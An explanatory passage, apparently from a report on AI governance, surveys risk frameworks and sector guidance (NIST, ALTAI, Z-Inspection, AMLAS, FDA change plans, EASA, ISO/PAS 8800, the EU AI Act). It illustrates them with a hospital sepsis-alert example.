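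In the sepsis example, the team was mapping when it listed the people affected and the possible harms, and measuring when it tested the alert on old records. The suspension rules are part of managing, and the duty manager's authority is part of governing. Levene and colleagues recommend keeping the identified risks in a risk register, and the table above could be the start of one.

The team left out an important step, deciding whether to use AI for the task at all, which comes first in NIST's *Manage*. Suppose a paper score based on pulse, temperature and breathing would catch 38 of the 50 cases a month, with as many false alarms as the software. The software, which catches 45, would then add only seven. That is probably still worth having, but the hospital should compare it with what spending the same money on more nurses would achieve.

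Managing accounts for 13 of the framework's 72 outcomes, according to the legal site JD Supra. Mondaq, a similar site, lists some of these outcomes, including documenting the risks that remain for buyers and users, responding to unforeseen risks, and deciding who is responsible for deactivating a system. The sepsis team has decided who is responsible for deactivating its system, but it has no plan yet for an unforeseen risk, such as a software update that reorders the patient list.

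NIST's Playbook of suggested actions, which it plans to update after revising the framework, is most useful as a reminder of what to consider. The team still has to set the limits, because NIST developed the framework with more than 240 organisations, which were unlikely to agree on a limit for missed sepsis cases.

### ALTAI and the problem of box-ticking

In 2020 the EU expert group published the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), a set of questions that organisations answer about their own systems. *Trustworthiness Assurance Assessment for High-Risk AI-Based Systems* (Stettinger, Weissensteiner and Khastgir, 2024) explains that the list follows the seven requirements in the group's 2019 guidelines. ALTAI's questions include whether the organisation has a procedure to prevent users from relying on the system too much, and whether someone can safely stop it.

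Critics say checklists invite box-ticking. For example, a hospital asked whether someone can stop the alert safely can truthfully answer yes because the software has an off switch, even if only the supplier's engineers can use it, and only from nine to five. Di Scala and colleagues find that ALTAI's glossary also leaves its terms open to interpretation, which makes box-ticking easier for a careless or cynical team.

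The hospital can make the exercise more useful by requiring each answer to include a name, a document and the date when somebody last tried the procedure, instead of accepting a bare yes or no. An answer such as "The duty manager can suspend the alert from any ward computer and did so in a drill on 4 May" is hard to write without checking the facts, and an auditor can verify it. Somebody who did not write the answers should read them, preferably a person who will use the system.

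Di Scala and colleagues suggest another remedy, a standard vocabulary that links each function of a system to the principles it supports or harms. For example, a developer could enter "ranks items by popularity" and learn that this may reduce diversity. They intend the vocabulary to give developers insight and caution against using it as a "stamp of approval". It is still a proposal, and someone would have to update it as the technology and rules change.

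### Z-Inspection and a genetic risk score

In Z-Inspection, which Roberto Zicari and others described in 2021, people from several professions examine one system together. Unlike filling in a form, this lets them ask each other follow-up questions. They begin by writing scenarios of how people would use the system, then compare the developers' claims with the evidence. They describe problems in their own words before sorting them under the EU group's seven requirements, because a team that starts from the requirements may find only problems that fit them.

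In *Co-design for Trustworthy AI*, Beuthan, Coffee and colleagues (2026) applied the method to XPRS, a tool from Seoul National University that helps doctors explain polygenic risk scores to patients. A polygenic risk score adds up the small effects of many genetic variants to estimate a person's inherited risk of a disease, in this case type 2 diabetes. XPRS shows which genes and variants raised or lowered the score. Three groups, covering medicine, technology, and ethics and law, worked separately to avoid influencing each other, then commented on each other's reports.

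The medical group found that nobody had specified which decision the score was meant to support. A doctor might use it to order more frequent blood tests, recommend exercise or prescribe a drug early, and each use would require different evidence and a different screen. The group also doubted that the explanations would help in a consultation. Even a correct chart of genetic variants may be useless to a doctor with ten minutes, or to a patient who mistakes a high score for a diagnosis.

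Some findings came close to turning a component into a test. On privacy, the group asked whether XPRS needed so much genetic data, and proposed calculating the score with smaller sets of variants to see how much less accurate it became. If a tenth of the data did almost as well, using all of it would be hard to justify. The fairness concern was that the developers had trained and validated XPRS on East Asian data, mainly from Korea and Japan. The technical group wanted a warning whenever a patient fell outside the range of the training data, though it recognised that doctors would ignore warnings that appeared too often.

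The technical group also proposed a minimum accuracy for XPRS. If its accuracy fell below a medically acceptable level, the software would notify doctors, developers and the authorities, and nobody would use it until its accuracy recovered. But the group did not say what level was acceptable, or whether developers, hospitals or regulators should enforce the suspension. The hospital in the sepsis example had to settle both points before it could apply its rule.

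The inspection mostly changed the plans for the tool. The team concluded that explanations should be a main aim of the design, with separate versions for doctors and patients. It recommended specifying the intended users, intended use and "do-not-use" cases from the start, and planned a study of whether the explanations improve people's understanding and decisions. It judged XPRS not yet ready for clinical use. These results are useful while the tool is still easy to change, but they cover only the first part of turning a component into a design requirement. The report gives no thresholds or test results, so a hospital couldn't use it to decide whether to buy the tool.

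Its independence was also limited, because two of the tool's developers belonged to the medical group and co-wrote the report. Involving them makes sense for a method intended to improve a design, since they know the system best and have to make the changes, but a buyer shouldn't treat the result as an outside audit.

For the human rights assessment, the ethics and law group had ChatGPT draft a list of risks using a Council of Europe method called HUDERIA. The draft raised points that the group had missed, but it needed substantial correction, and discussion was difficult because nobody could explain the entries or felt responsible for them. A company can now complete an entire checklist this way in minutes. An auditor will more easily spot a checklist that nobody has thought about by asking a member of staff to defend each answer in person.

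### Assurance cases and the six stages of AMLAS

An assurance case, unlike a list of answered questions, has to show how the evidence supports a conclusion. Its writers state a claim about the system in a particular setting, then keep breaking it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly. They also record their assumptions. Industries such as nuclear power and air traffic control already require assurance cases about safety, which are called safety cases.

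*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), from the University of York, adapts this approach to machine learning. Its six stages run alongside the development of the model. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the method with a self-driving car that has to recognise stop signs. The table adds the hospital's alert.

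| Stage | Stop signs | Sepsis alert |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Detect stop signs within 80 metres in 95% of video frames | Warn two hours before onset in at least 85% of cases on adult general wards |
| 2. Requirements for the model | A detection score of at least 0.90, in listed levels of rain, fog, glare and damage | At most 15% missed in each patient group, and with blood results two hours late |
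| 3. Data | Remove German signs not used on British roads; add artificial images of heavy rain | Use records from the same kinds of ward, with enough Black patients to test |
| 4. Learning | Choose between candidate models and log the reasons | Log why the engineers dropped the oxygen reading |
| 5. Verification | Test on separate, harder images and find how much fog causes failure | Test on the second year's records, with results delayed on purpose |
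| 6. Deployment | Repeat the tests on the car's own computer, then monitor | Run the alert silently on live data, then count misses every month |

The figure in the first stage comes from an argument about the whole car. Engineers might combine the number of stop signs a careful human driver misses per 1,000 miles with the number of signs the car will pass. They also need to know how many video frames the car requires to identify a sign and how much distance it needs to brake on a bad road. Paterson and colleagues use such considerations to arrive at 95% of frames within 80 metres. The hospital did something similar when it compared its alert with nurses working unaided.

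Translating a safety requirement into a measure for the model can leave out something important. If a detector is right in 95% of frames and its misses are scattered, they do little harm, because at 50 kilometres per hour a camera that records 30 frames a second captures about 170 of them in the last 80 metres. But a detector that finds 19 signs in every frame and never finds the twentieth could have the same score, and the car would drive straight through the junction with the missed sign. An average across all patients can similarly hide poor results for one group, which is why the hospital set a separate limit for each group. Paterson and colleagues acknowledge that defining precise metrics for safety requirements is still an open problem.

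Part of the hospital's assurance case might read as follows.

- Claim: on this hospital's adult general wards, the alert is acceptably safe as an addition to nurses' routine observations.
  - Context: 1,000 patients a month and 20 nurses per shift; no children, maternity patients or intensive care.
  - Assumption: nurses continue their observations, because the alert misses about one case in ten.
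  - Argument: the team identified four ways in which the alert could cause harm, and the alert is acceptably safe if each is within its limit.
    - Claim 1: the alert misses no more than 15% of cases.
      - Evidence: it missed 58 of 600 in records that the engineers had not used before.
    - Claim 2: it misses no more than 15% of cases among Black patients.
      - Evidence: it missed 14 of 120 in the same records.
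    - Claim 3: nurses receive no more than one alarm per shift on average.
      - Evidence: 0.6 in the simulation, and a similar figure from the trial on two wards.

A reader who disagrees with the argument can identify exactly which part they reject. They may accept all the evidence but object that the argument works only if the team has thought of every serious harm. This is a real weakness, as an example from Paterson and colleagues shows. Clinical use of an AI system for diagnosing prostate cancer revealed a hazard that its designers had not identified. The system could correctly classify a sample as cancerous but mark too little of the diseased tissue. The discovery led to a reassessment of the original hazard analysis.

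Festor and others used AMLAS on an application closer to the hospital's, the AI Clinician, which recommends doses of fluids and of drugs that raise blood pressure for intensive care patients with sepsis. Paterson and colleagues report that the first two stages were a significant challenge. Clinicians, developers and safety engineers had to work out together which treatments would be unsafe and how the model could contribute to them.

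AMLAS covers one component, so a hospital would still need a safety case for the whole system, including the screens and the staff. It was designed for models that learn from labelled examples, such as records marked "sepsis" or "no sepsis". Large language models were not its main focus, so a benefits office couldn't simply apply it to a chatbot.

The same structure can also be used for components other than safety. Stettinger and colleagues propose an argument that covers all seven of the EU group's requirements and includes restrictions on use, known cases of failure and human factors. A broader argument can more easily include weak evidence, because a claim such as "the system supports human dignity" is harder to test than a miss rate.

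### When the conclusion comes first

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had recently prepared a safety case for the fleet. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, reported in 2009 that the work had suffered from a widespread assumption that the aircraft was safe because it had flown successfully for about 30 years. People treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm this. BAE Systems had left roughly 40% of the hazards open, and the officials and advisers who should have challenged this did not.

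An assurance case is prone to confirmation bias because its writers state the conclusion first and then look for support, and they usually work for an organisation that wants to use or sell the system. To show that it set its limits for acceptable results before seeing any, a hospital can date the limits and store them where the project team can't edit them unnoticed.

Another remedy is to record doubts in the assurance case itself, next to the claims they could undermine. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who study these cases, call such doubts "defeaters" and want authors to look for them actively. Claim 2 should have one, because 14 misses in only 120 patient cases is compatible with a true miss rate of about 7% to 19%. The alert may therefore exceed its 15% limit for Black patients. If the observed rate stayed the same, the hospital would need about 450 patient cases to bring the top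 of that range down to 15%. Collecting them would take nearly four years on its own wards, or one year if four similar hospitals pooled their records.

The hospital might reasonably go ahead in the meantime, since the alert probably still finds more cases in this group than nurses do unaided. But it should record that it went ahead with the doubt unresolved, who accepted that, and when they will review it, because a reader should worry more about a case that lists no doubts than about one that lists several.

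People are bad at doubting their own work, so somebody else should also look for flaws in the argument. The OCC, the US regulator of national banks, includes internal audit and independent challenge in the framework its examiners use to assess banks' use of SI (OCC, 2026). The challenger needs access to the data, enough expertise to use them, and the authority to delay the launch. It also helps if the challenger's pay and promotion don't depend on the launch date. This is easier for a large bank to arrange than for a small hospital, but hospitals could exchange reviewers.

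Suppose a doctor from another hospital reviews the alert and asks where the 600 cases came from. The engineers had left out 150 patients who already had sepsis when they reached the ward, much as Wong and colleagues left out the earliest cases when they tested Epic's alert. With those patients included, the alert gave a timely warning in only 542 of 750 cases, or 72%. The team rewrites Claim 1 to cover only patients who develop sepsis after they arrive, and adds a check on arrival to the nurses' routine.

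## Guidance in medicine, transport and critical infrastructure

The team that specified the sepsis alert had to set its own limits, tests and suspension rules because general frameworks leave those choices open. Medicine, aviation and road transport already had safety standards and accident records when machine learning arrived. Guidance in these fields is more specific about what a provider has to show, but it gives some components much less attention than the general frameworks do.

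### FUTURE-AI

The *BMJ* published FUTURE-AI, a guideline for AI in healthcare, in 2025. According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, 117 experts from 50 countries developed it. FUTURE stands for its six principles: fairness, universality, traceability, usability, robustness and explainability. Universality means that a system works beyond the hospital where its developers built it. The guideline divides the principles into thirty practices, from design to monitoring.

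According to *ESR Essentials*, an article on judging the value of radiology AI, the experts reached agreement by the Delphi method. In a Delphi study, experts rate proposals separately, see a summary of the group's answers, and then rate the proposals again, usually over several rounds. This makes it harder for one prominent expert to dominate. The list changed along the way, since *ESR Essentials* describes a version with 28 items. Such a consensus is good evidence of what specialists consider sensible, but it doesn't show that the practices prevent harm.

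One recommendation, under universality, is to define the intended use and the users' requirements. *ESR Essentials* points out that this also draws attention to differences between hospitals in their patients, equipment and computer systems. Suppose a provider develops a sepsis alert in a hospital whose laboratory returns blood results within an hour. To follow the recommendation, the provider would ask how long other laboratories take and state the longest delay the alert can tolerate. A hospital with longer delays could then rule out the product before buying it.

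Another recommendation is continuous quality control of the system's inputs and outputs. Suppose a laboratory changes the units in which it reports lactate, a substance that often rises in sepsis, so that a result of 36 milligrams per decilitre becomes 4 millimoles per litre. If the alert is still set to the old units, it will treat a dangerously high result as a low one. A check for impossible values might miss the error, because 4 is plausible in either unit, but a check on the daily average would catch it quickly, because the average would fall to a ninth of its usual level.

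### The device regulators' ten principles

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) brings together national authorities that decide which medical devices companies may sell. IMDRF's *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2025) contains ten principles. They are practically identical to a list that the US, UK and Canadian regulators issued in 2021, according to Al-Faruque and Mezher (2025), in *IMDRF finalizes good machine learning practice, software risk documents*. In short, manufacturers should

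1. understand the device's intended purpose and involve several professions throughout its life,
2. follow good practice in software engineering, device design and security,
3. evaluate the device on data that represent the intended patients,
4. keep training data independent of test data,
5. choose a suitable reference standard, meaning the method that settles the right answer for each case,
6. fit the model to the available data and the intended purpose,
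7. assess how people perform with the device, as well as the device alone,
8. test under clinically relevant conditions,
9. give users clear, essential information, and
10. monitor the device in use and manage the risks of retraining it.

Several of these principles address mistakes peculiar to machine learning. The IMDRF asks manufacturers to keep training and test data independent, and to consider links between them through patients, sites and the way staff collected the data. Suppose an engineer building a sepsis model divides 10,000 hospital stays at random into training and test data. A patient with six stays will probably appear in both, so the model can score well by recognising her unusual blood results without learning much about sepsis. Keeping all of a patient's stays in the same dataset solves that problem, but the model could still score well by recognising patterns specific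 to a hospital. To check for that, the engineer needs test data from a hospital that supplied no training data.

Under the fifth principle, a manufacturer documents why its reference standard suits the intended purpose. This is relevant to the dispute over Epic's first sepsis model, which Epic had tested against billing codes. That choice would have been difficult to justify for a model meant to give early warning.

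The seventh principle is more demanding than Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires providers to make human oversight possible. Under the principle, the manufacturer also has to find out how well the nurse and the alert perform together, including whether she relies on the alert too much.

The principles do not mention fairness by name, but they cover the part that a manufacturer can measure, through representative data and separate results for subgroups. They recommend disclosing the basis of a model's output only "to the extent possible". Users should have a way to report concerns to the manufacturer, but the principles give patients no means of redress. Device regulators traditionally judge products and leave negligent treatment and compensation to courts and professional bodies. A hospital that treated the ten principles as a complete account of trustworthy AI would have no plan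 for handling complaints.

The IMDRF describes the principles, which contain no numerical limits, as a call to action for standards bodies and regulators. IMDRF's April 2026 draft, *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), links each principle to steps in a device's life. Generative AI may need further guidance, because a manufacturer may build its device on a general-purpose model that another company trained, and methods for measuring such models' errors are still developing. In an August 2026 discussion paper, the US regulator of medical devices asked how it should assess these devices before sale and monitor them afterwards (FDA, 2026).

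### Approving an update in advance

American medical device regulation assumes that a device will stay much the same after approval. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and generally requires another application for significant later changes. This process is better suited to a device such as an artificial hip than to an AI model that its manufacturer could improve every few months.

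A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA approve certain updates to a medical device before the manufacturer makes them. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024, reissued August 2025), the manufacturer uses the plan to describe the changes it intends to make, explain how it will develop, test and install them, and assess their benefits and risks. The FDA reviews the plan with the device.

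One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is intensive care software that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain it on more data to reduce false alarms. The manufacturer may install the new version if false alarms fall significantly and sensitivity stays within a set margin of the original's. The FDA left the figures blank, but if the original caught 90% of episodes and the plan allowed a loss of up to three percentage points, the new version would have to catch at least 87%.

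The manufacturer runs both versions on 1,000 new episodes. The original catches 900 and the new version 890. The original alone catches 40 of these episodes, and the new version alone catches 30. The new version therefore seems to have lost one point, but another 1,000 episodes might have given a different answer. The standard error of the difference is

√(40 + 30 − 10²/1,000) ≈ 8.4 episodes, or 0.84 percentage points.

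The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.6 points to a gain of 0.6. A 2.6-point loss is within the margin, so the new version passes on sensitivity. If false alarms have also fallen enough, the manufacturer updates the labelling, tells users, records the change and installs the new version without another application. With only 300 episodes and the same proportions, the interval would have extended to a loss of 4.0 points and the update would have failed. A manufacturer that wants to use its plan therefore has a reason to collect plenty of test data.

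In the FDA's example, the manufacturer compares the new version with the original device. If it could compare each version with the one before, five updates that each lowered sensitivity by two percentage points might all pass, and sensitivity would fall from 90% to 80%.

Other examples from the FDA show where a plan's authority ends.

| Update | Does it need a new application? |
|---|---|
| Software that analyses skin lesions runs on two more phones, whose cameras meet the plan's specifications | No |
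| The same software uses a heat-sensing camera that the plan does not mention | Yes |
| The retrained intensive care alarm can also predict instability before it begins, and the manufacturer wants to claim this | Yes |
| The manufacturer retrains ventilator software as planned, but has to test it against a different reference standard | Yes |

In the third of these, the model has improved, but nobody has reviewed how to test a prediction, and doctors might respond to one differently, for instance by treating patients who would never have become unstable. In the ventilator example, the plan included the change, but the FDA had approved it on the condition of a particular test. A manufacturer that departs from its plan will generally be selling an illegal device, which the FDA can have seized.

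Few manufacturers use these plans. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* that Patryk Dabek and colleagues found plans for 43, or 5.4%, of the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Of those plans, 72% reported all four elements the researchers looked for, including a plan for notifying users. Dabek and colleagues call the low figure a possible missed opportunity and say that the barriers remain unidentified. One barrier may be that a manufacturer has to know its next improvement, and how to test it, before the first version reaches a hospital. Some devices may also have had no planned changes that needed approval.

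International principles followed in August 2026. Under the IMDRF's *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026), every change must stay within the original intended purpose, and a revision of the plan itself will usually need fresh approval. Plans can also allow local changes to adapt a device to a particular hospital or patient. This could help with the large differences between hospitals that Wong and colleagues found when they tested Epic's second model. Local changes also mean that two hospitals may own the same product but run different versions, so an error report is of little use unless it identifies the version. The IMDRF warns that some countries may not accept these plans, in which case a manufacturer might have to delay an update there or maintain an older version.

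### Aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classifies AI by the role people play alongside it. EASA (2026) described four levels in a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities.

| Level | What the AI does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no direct user and no link to a decision | Sorts old engine readings for an archive |
| 1 | Helps people gather information, analyse it or decide | Suggests airports to a pilot who has to divert |
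| 2 | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight | Steers around a storm while the pilot watches |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention at the time | Flies cargo with nobody on board |

In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the flight school manager Andrew Mitchell explains that people can override the AI at level 3A but not at level 3B. He says EASA does not expect to approve level 2 or 3A systems before 2035, or level 3B systems until 2050.

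The levels describe how much authority a system has, not how dangerous it is. A level 1 system could still contribute to a crash by suggesting an airport with too short a runway, so EASA also considers the effect on safety.

#### Why learned software is hard to certify

Engineers traditionally certify aircraft software by tracing its code to requirements. They start with what the aircraft must do and divide that into requirements for each system, then for the software, and finally into requirements detailed enough to program directly. One of these might be to discard any altitude reading that differs by more than ten metres from the two before it. An inspector can ask which requirement a line of code serves, or ask to see the code and test for a requirement. Code that serves no requirement is suspect because it might do something nobody intended. For critical software, the engineers must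 also show that their tests exercise all of the code.

Suppose a company builds a neural network that finds the runway in camera images. The program that runs the network is short and easy to trace, since it mostly multiplies and adds numbers. But the network's behaviour depends on perhaps ten million numerical weights learned in training, and no engineer can say which requirement a given weight serves. The company also cannot write detailed requirements for what a runway looks like, pixel by pixel, in every light, which is largely why it needs machine learning.

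Code coverage, the usual measure of testing, is also meaningless for a neural network. Processing one photograph of a runway can run nearly every line of the program, so the engineers could report almost complete coverage after a single test.

Regulators have reached similar conclusions. EASA writes that the behaviour of such systems may be hard to describe fully by passing requirements down from one level to the next. The UK's Military Aviation Authority (2025) also finds that the significant differences lie in the low-level requirements and their verification. It considers a solution impossible to prescribe at present "without architectural mitigation", which means designing the rest of the system to contain the problem. For example, a conventional program could compare the runway position given by the network with the position from satellite navigation, and reject it if the two are more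 than 50 metres apart. Engineers can trace that program in the ordinary way. The check helps only when satellite navigation works, so the company would still need to know how often the network and satellite navigation might fail together.

#### What EASA would accept instead

EASA's main approach is "learning assurance", which shifts much of the proof from the code to the data and training. In a 2021 paper reported by Aviation Today (2021), EASA called for evidence that the data are correct and representative and that the learning process is sound. It considered the main challenge to be guaranteeing that a network trained on samples will also perform adequately on data not used in training.

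For the runway camera, the company would first define the conditions in which the system may operate. Suppose it allows five types of runway, four kinds of weather and three kinds of light. That makes 60 combinations, and a collection of 100,000 photographs might include only 40 of wet grass at dusk. Even if the network gets all 40 right, it could still fail in about 7% of such landings. Taking more photographs of these conditions or excluding grass runways at dusk would be better than relying on a high average over the whole collection.

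EASA's current guidance has four themes: AI assurance, including data management; transparency and explainability; human oversight and human factors; and ethics and societal acceptance. For oversight, EASA expects the person to have a workable role with suitable training, alerts and means of recovery, and says that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

EASA applies this reasoning to software tools as well. Suppose a tool detects cracks in photographs of a wing. If an inspector examines every photograph herself, EASA suggests that the tool may need no formal qualification. If she looks only at the photographs it flags, someone has to establish that it rarely misses a crack. The classification depends on what she does in practice, much as it does for the benefits clerk under American rules. An aviation authority, however, is more likely to have its own inspectors who can observe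 this in person.

EASA published its 283-page guidance for levels 1 and 2 in March 2024. In June 2026, it proposed a new issue that also covers level 3 and additional techniques, such as reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error (EASA, 2026). Comments closed on 12 August.

Turning guidance into rules is taking longer. On 10 November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, a proposal with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. EASA presents it as a response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025) reported that the public had three months to comment. A second proposal is meant to connect the general specifications to existing aviation rules. In September 2026, EASA still described NPA 2025-07 as a proposal.

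EASA's proposal is cautious. The agency told Halldale that it would initially limit how critical an AI system's function can be, and that certified systems could not learn while in operation. Engineers would retrain them on the ground and introduce each new version through a controlled, documented change.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants tighter limits. It told Halldale that AI should have no operational authority in safety-critical settings, "even limited", and that black-box AI is unsuitable there. This would rule out most of level 2. The association has a good point about accountability, because a captain can't sensibly answer for a decision she could neither understand nor prevent. But EASA notes that some AI applications reduce risks in ways that conventional methods can't. If a collision-avoidance system has a much better record than pilots, insisting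 on human authority could lead to more deaths.

American guidance differs in tone. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, advises people to treat AI as a tool and avoid describing it in human terms, while EASA writes of cooperation and collaboration between humans and AI. The FAA also wants separate assurance methods for "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, and "learning" AI, which keeps changing. An industry standard may bring the two regulators' approaches closer. As of August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), an American and a European standards body, planned to publish joint guidelines for machine learning in aircraft in June 2026. Their committee had been working since 2019.

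### Road vehicles

Carmakers already had two relevant safety standards when ISO published its specification on AI, ISO/PAS 8800, in 2024. According to slides by the consultancy Critical Systems Labs, ISO 26262 concerns whether a function is correctly implemented, ISO 21448 concerns whether the function, as specified, is safe enough, and ISO/PAS 8800 adds the question of whether people can trust the AI system's decisions.

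Three ISO documents apply to failures in a car that brakes automatically for pedestrians. ISO 26262 covers faults, such as a faulty memory chip that loses the camera's signal. ISO 21448 covers limits on performance when every part works, such as when low sun dazzles the camera. It would also cover a model that fails to recognise a woman in a wheelchair, in clear view of the camera, because the training data contained very few wheelchairs. But engineers also need to know how to find that gap in the data and what would show that retraining had closed it. ISO/PAS 8800 concentrates on such questions about the AI itself.

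The document sets out principles for building an assurance case for each project, rather than a list of tests. Critical Systems Labs quotes its statement that "it is not possible to provide detailed requirements" that would make the remaining risk acceptably low. This approach is probably right for a technology whose failures depend so much on the data and the setting, but it makes compliance harder to judge, because two carmakers can both follow the document and set very different limits.

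The wheelchair example also shows how unfairness can go unnoticed in a safety argument. Suppose the model detects 99.5% of pedestrians on foot and 97% of those in wheelchairs, and one pedestrian in 100 uses a wheelchair. The overall detection rate is 99.48%, which would pass a requirement of 99.4%, but the car misses people in wheelchairs six times as often as people on foot. An engineer who treats detection purely as a safety problem has little reason to calculate the two rates separately unless somebody has listed wheelchair use among the conditions to test.

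### Critical infrastructure

In April 2026 NIST published a concept note for a profile on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water supplies. The note describes the planned profile, so it contains no requirements for operators.

The profile will have to cover a wider range of systems than the guidance for medicine or transport. The US government counts sixteen sectors as critical infrastructure, including hospitals, banks, dams and farms. A profile general enough to suit them all may not add much to the framework, but specific guidance on pumps, for example, will be of little use to a bank.

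Still, some problems are common in this field and easy to overlook in a general framework. Many frameworks rely on the assumption that stopping a system makes it safe. Suppose a water company uses AI to set the dose of chlorine. If the software shuts down and dosing stops with it, the water may become unsafe to drink. The company needs a fallback, such as a fixed dose that a chemist has approved, and staff who have practised switching to it. Updates can also be slow. A hospital's supplier could correct a software fault in a week, but if a plant can safely change its control software only during an annual shutdown, a similar fault might last for months, and operators will need some other way to limit the damage.

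Version 2.0 of NIST's framework is still in draft, so NIST may also have to decide which version the profile applies. An operator that starts work now could begin with its fallback procedures, because it will need them under either version.

### Why the fields ask for different things

| | Medical devices | Aviation | Road vehicles | Critical infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether the system is acceptable | A regulator or an approved assessor, for most riskier devices | An aviation authority | The manufacturer, and in Europe also an authority that approves the type of vehicle | Mostly the operator, within its sector's rules |
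| Main evidence | Results on representative patients, and of staff using the device | Evidence about data and training, tests within a defined domain, and safeguards around the model | An assurance case for the project | Left to the operator under NIST's voluntary framework |
| Updates | Some approved in advance, where regulators accept change plans | Controlled changes; no learning in operation under EASA's proposal | The manufacturer has to revisit its assurance case | The operator's own procedures |
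| What tends to recede | Explanation and redress | Fairness | Fairness, and explanation to people outside the car | Fairness, where systems control equipment |

Some of these differences come from what people can test. Medical regulators can ask for direct evidence of performance because manufacturers can safely test many devices on old records. In aviation, testing alone can't show that a system meets the strict targets for catastrophic failures, so authorities have always relied heavily on how engineers build it.

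Fairness gets less attention in aviation, partly for a good reason. A system that finds runways can hardly treat passengers differently, because everyone on board lands together. EASA's theme of ethics does cover discrimination, which becomes relevant if, for example, an airline uses AI to assess pilots. In infrastructure, too, the importance of fairness depends on what the system does. It is a much more serious concern for a model that chooses which neighbourhoods lose power in a shortage than for one that predicts faults in pumps. Engineers who are used to the second kind of model may overlook fairness when they work on the first.

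The need for explanation depends on who has to act and how quickly. A pilot who takes over from a failing system has seconds to understand what it was doing, so EASA includes explainability in one of its four themes. A radiologist has more time and can look at the scan herself, which may partly explain why the IMDRF's wording is weaker. In both fields, the explanation is mainly for the person operating the system. A pedestrian whom a car failed to detect may need an explanation just as much, but would probably have to go to court to get one.

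The fields can borrow from each other. No specialised regulator reviews updates to a benefits office's chatbot, but the office could put a change plan in its contract with the vendor. The plan could let the vendor install a new version if its accuracy is no more than one percentage point below the original's on test cases that the office keeps to itself, with separate results for people with irregular incomes. Any other change would need the office's consent. The office would then know which version drafted each refusal, and a vendor that retrains its model every night would have to stop doing so to keep the contract.

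## How frameworks gain legal force

No law requires a change plan, but a vendor that signs a contract containing one must follow it. Most frameworks are also voluntary. They become binding when a legislature, a buyer or a court attaches consequences to following them, usually in one of four ways.

| Route | What following the text achieves | Who judges whether the company followed it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
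| Presumption of compliance | Authorities presume that the company meets the legal requirements the text covers | Regulators and courts | European standards under the AI Act |
| Statutory defence | The company may escape liability for a violation | A court | Texas's defence for following NIST's guidance |
| Condition of government use or purchase | An agency may use the system, or a supplier keeps its contract | The agency | A benefits office that writes NIST's framework into a tender |
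| Evidence of reasonable care | The company has a better chance of persuading a court that it was not careless | A judge or jury | A lawsuit over a missed case of sepsis |

A company that ignores a standard usually breaks no law, but it can't cite the standard as evidence and has to make its case some other way, which can be expensive. For example, a manufacturer of sepsis alerts may have to convince a regulator from scratch that its procedures are adequate, while a competitor cites a standard.

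### What the AI Act took from the expert group

The EU expert group's seven requirements had no legal force in 2019. The AI Act turned many of them into duties for providers of high-risk systems. Articles 9 to 15 set requirements for the system itself. Article 17 requires a quality management system, meaning written procedures for designing, testing, monitoring and correcting what the company sells.

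| Expert group's requirement | Duties in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 | Elsewhere in the Act | No general duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Oversight (14) | Ban on some kinds of manipulation (5); assessment of effects on rights by some deployers (27) | Supporting people's autonomy |
| Technical robustness and safety | Risk management (9); accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (15) | | |
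| Privacy and data governance | Quality and governance of data (10) | Privacy, which the Act leaves mainly to data protection law | |
| Transparency | Technical documentation (11); logs (12); information for deployers (13) | Notices and explanations for the people affected (26, 50, 86) | Using models that people can follow |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Looking for bias in data and reducing it (10) | Accessibility (16); voluntary codes on inclusive design (95) | Consulting the people affected; achieving a given level of fairness |
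| Societal and environmental wellbeing | None | Voluntary codes (95); standards on energy use (40) | Reducing environmental harm |
| Accountability | Assigning responsibility to managers and staff (17); records (11, 12) | Complaints to an authority (85) | Compensating victims |

The requirements on safety, accuracy and security became law almost in full, probably because European product law had covered them for decades. Others changed. For example, the expert group wanted organisations to explain decisions to the people affected, but Article 13 requires the provider to inform the deployer. A family whose benefits stop can ask the benefits office for an explanation under Article 86, but the office can explain only as much as its vendor has told it.

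Fairness became narrower in the Act, where Article 10 requires providers to examine their data for biases that could harm people or lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take suitable measures against them. A model may well break discrimination law if it wrongly flags correct claims from one ethnic group at a rate 18 percentage points higher than another's, but the Act sets no numerical limit for judging such differences between groups.

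Of the seven requirements, environmental wellbeing gained the least legal force. Recital 27 lists all seven and encourages designers to apply them where possible, but recitals only help courts interpret a law and create no duties. Article 40 tells the Commission to ask for standards on documenting energy use, but none of the ten subjects in its main request to the standards bodies covers this.

Compensation was to have had its own law. The Commission proposed a directive on liability for AI in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025.

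### From a request to the Official Journal

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" without specifying the level. This is normal for European product laws, which since 1985 have mostly set only essential requirements and left the technical detail to standards. CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are national standards bodies, provide that detail for the AI Act. The European Commission described the procedure in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

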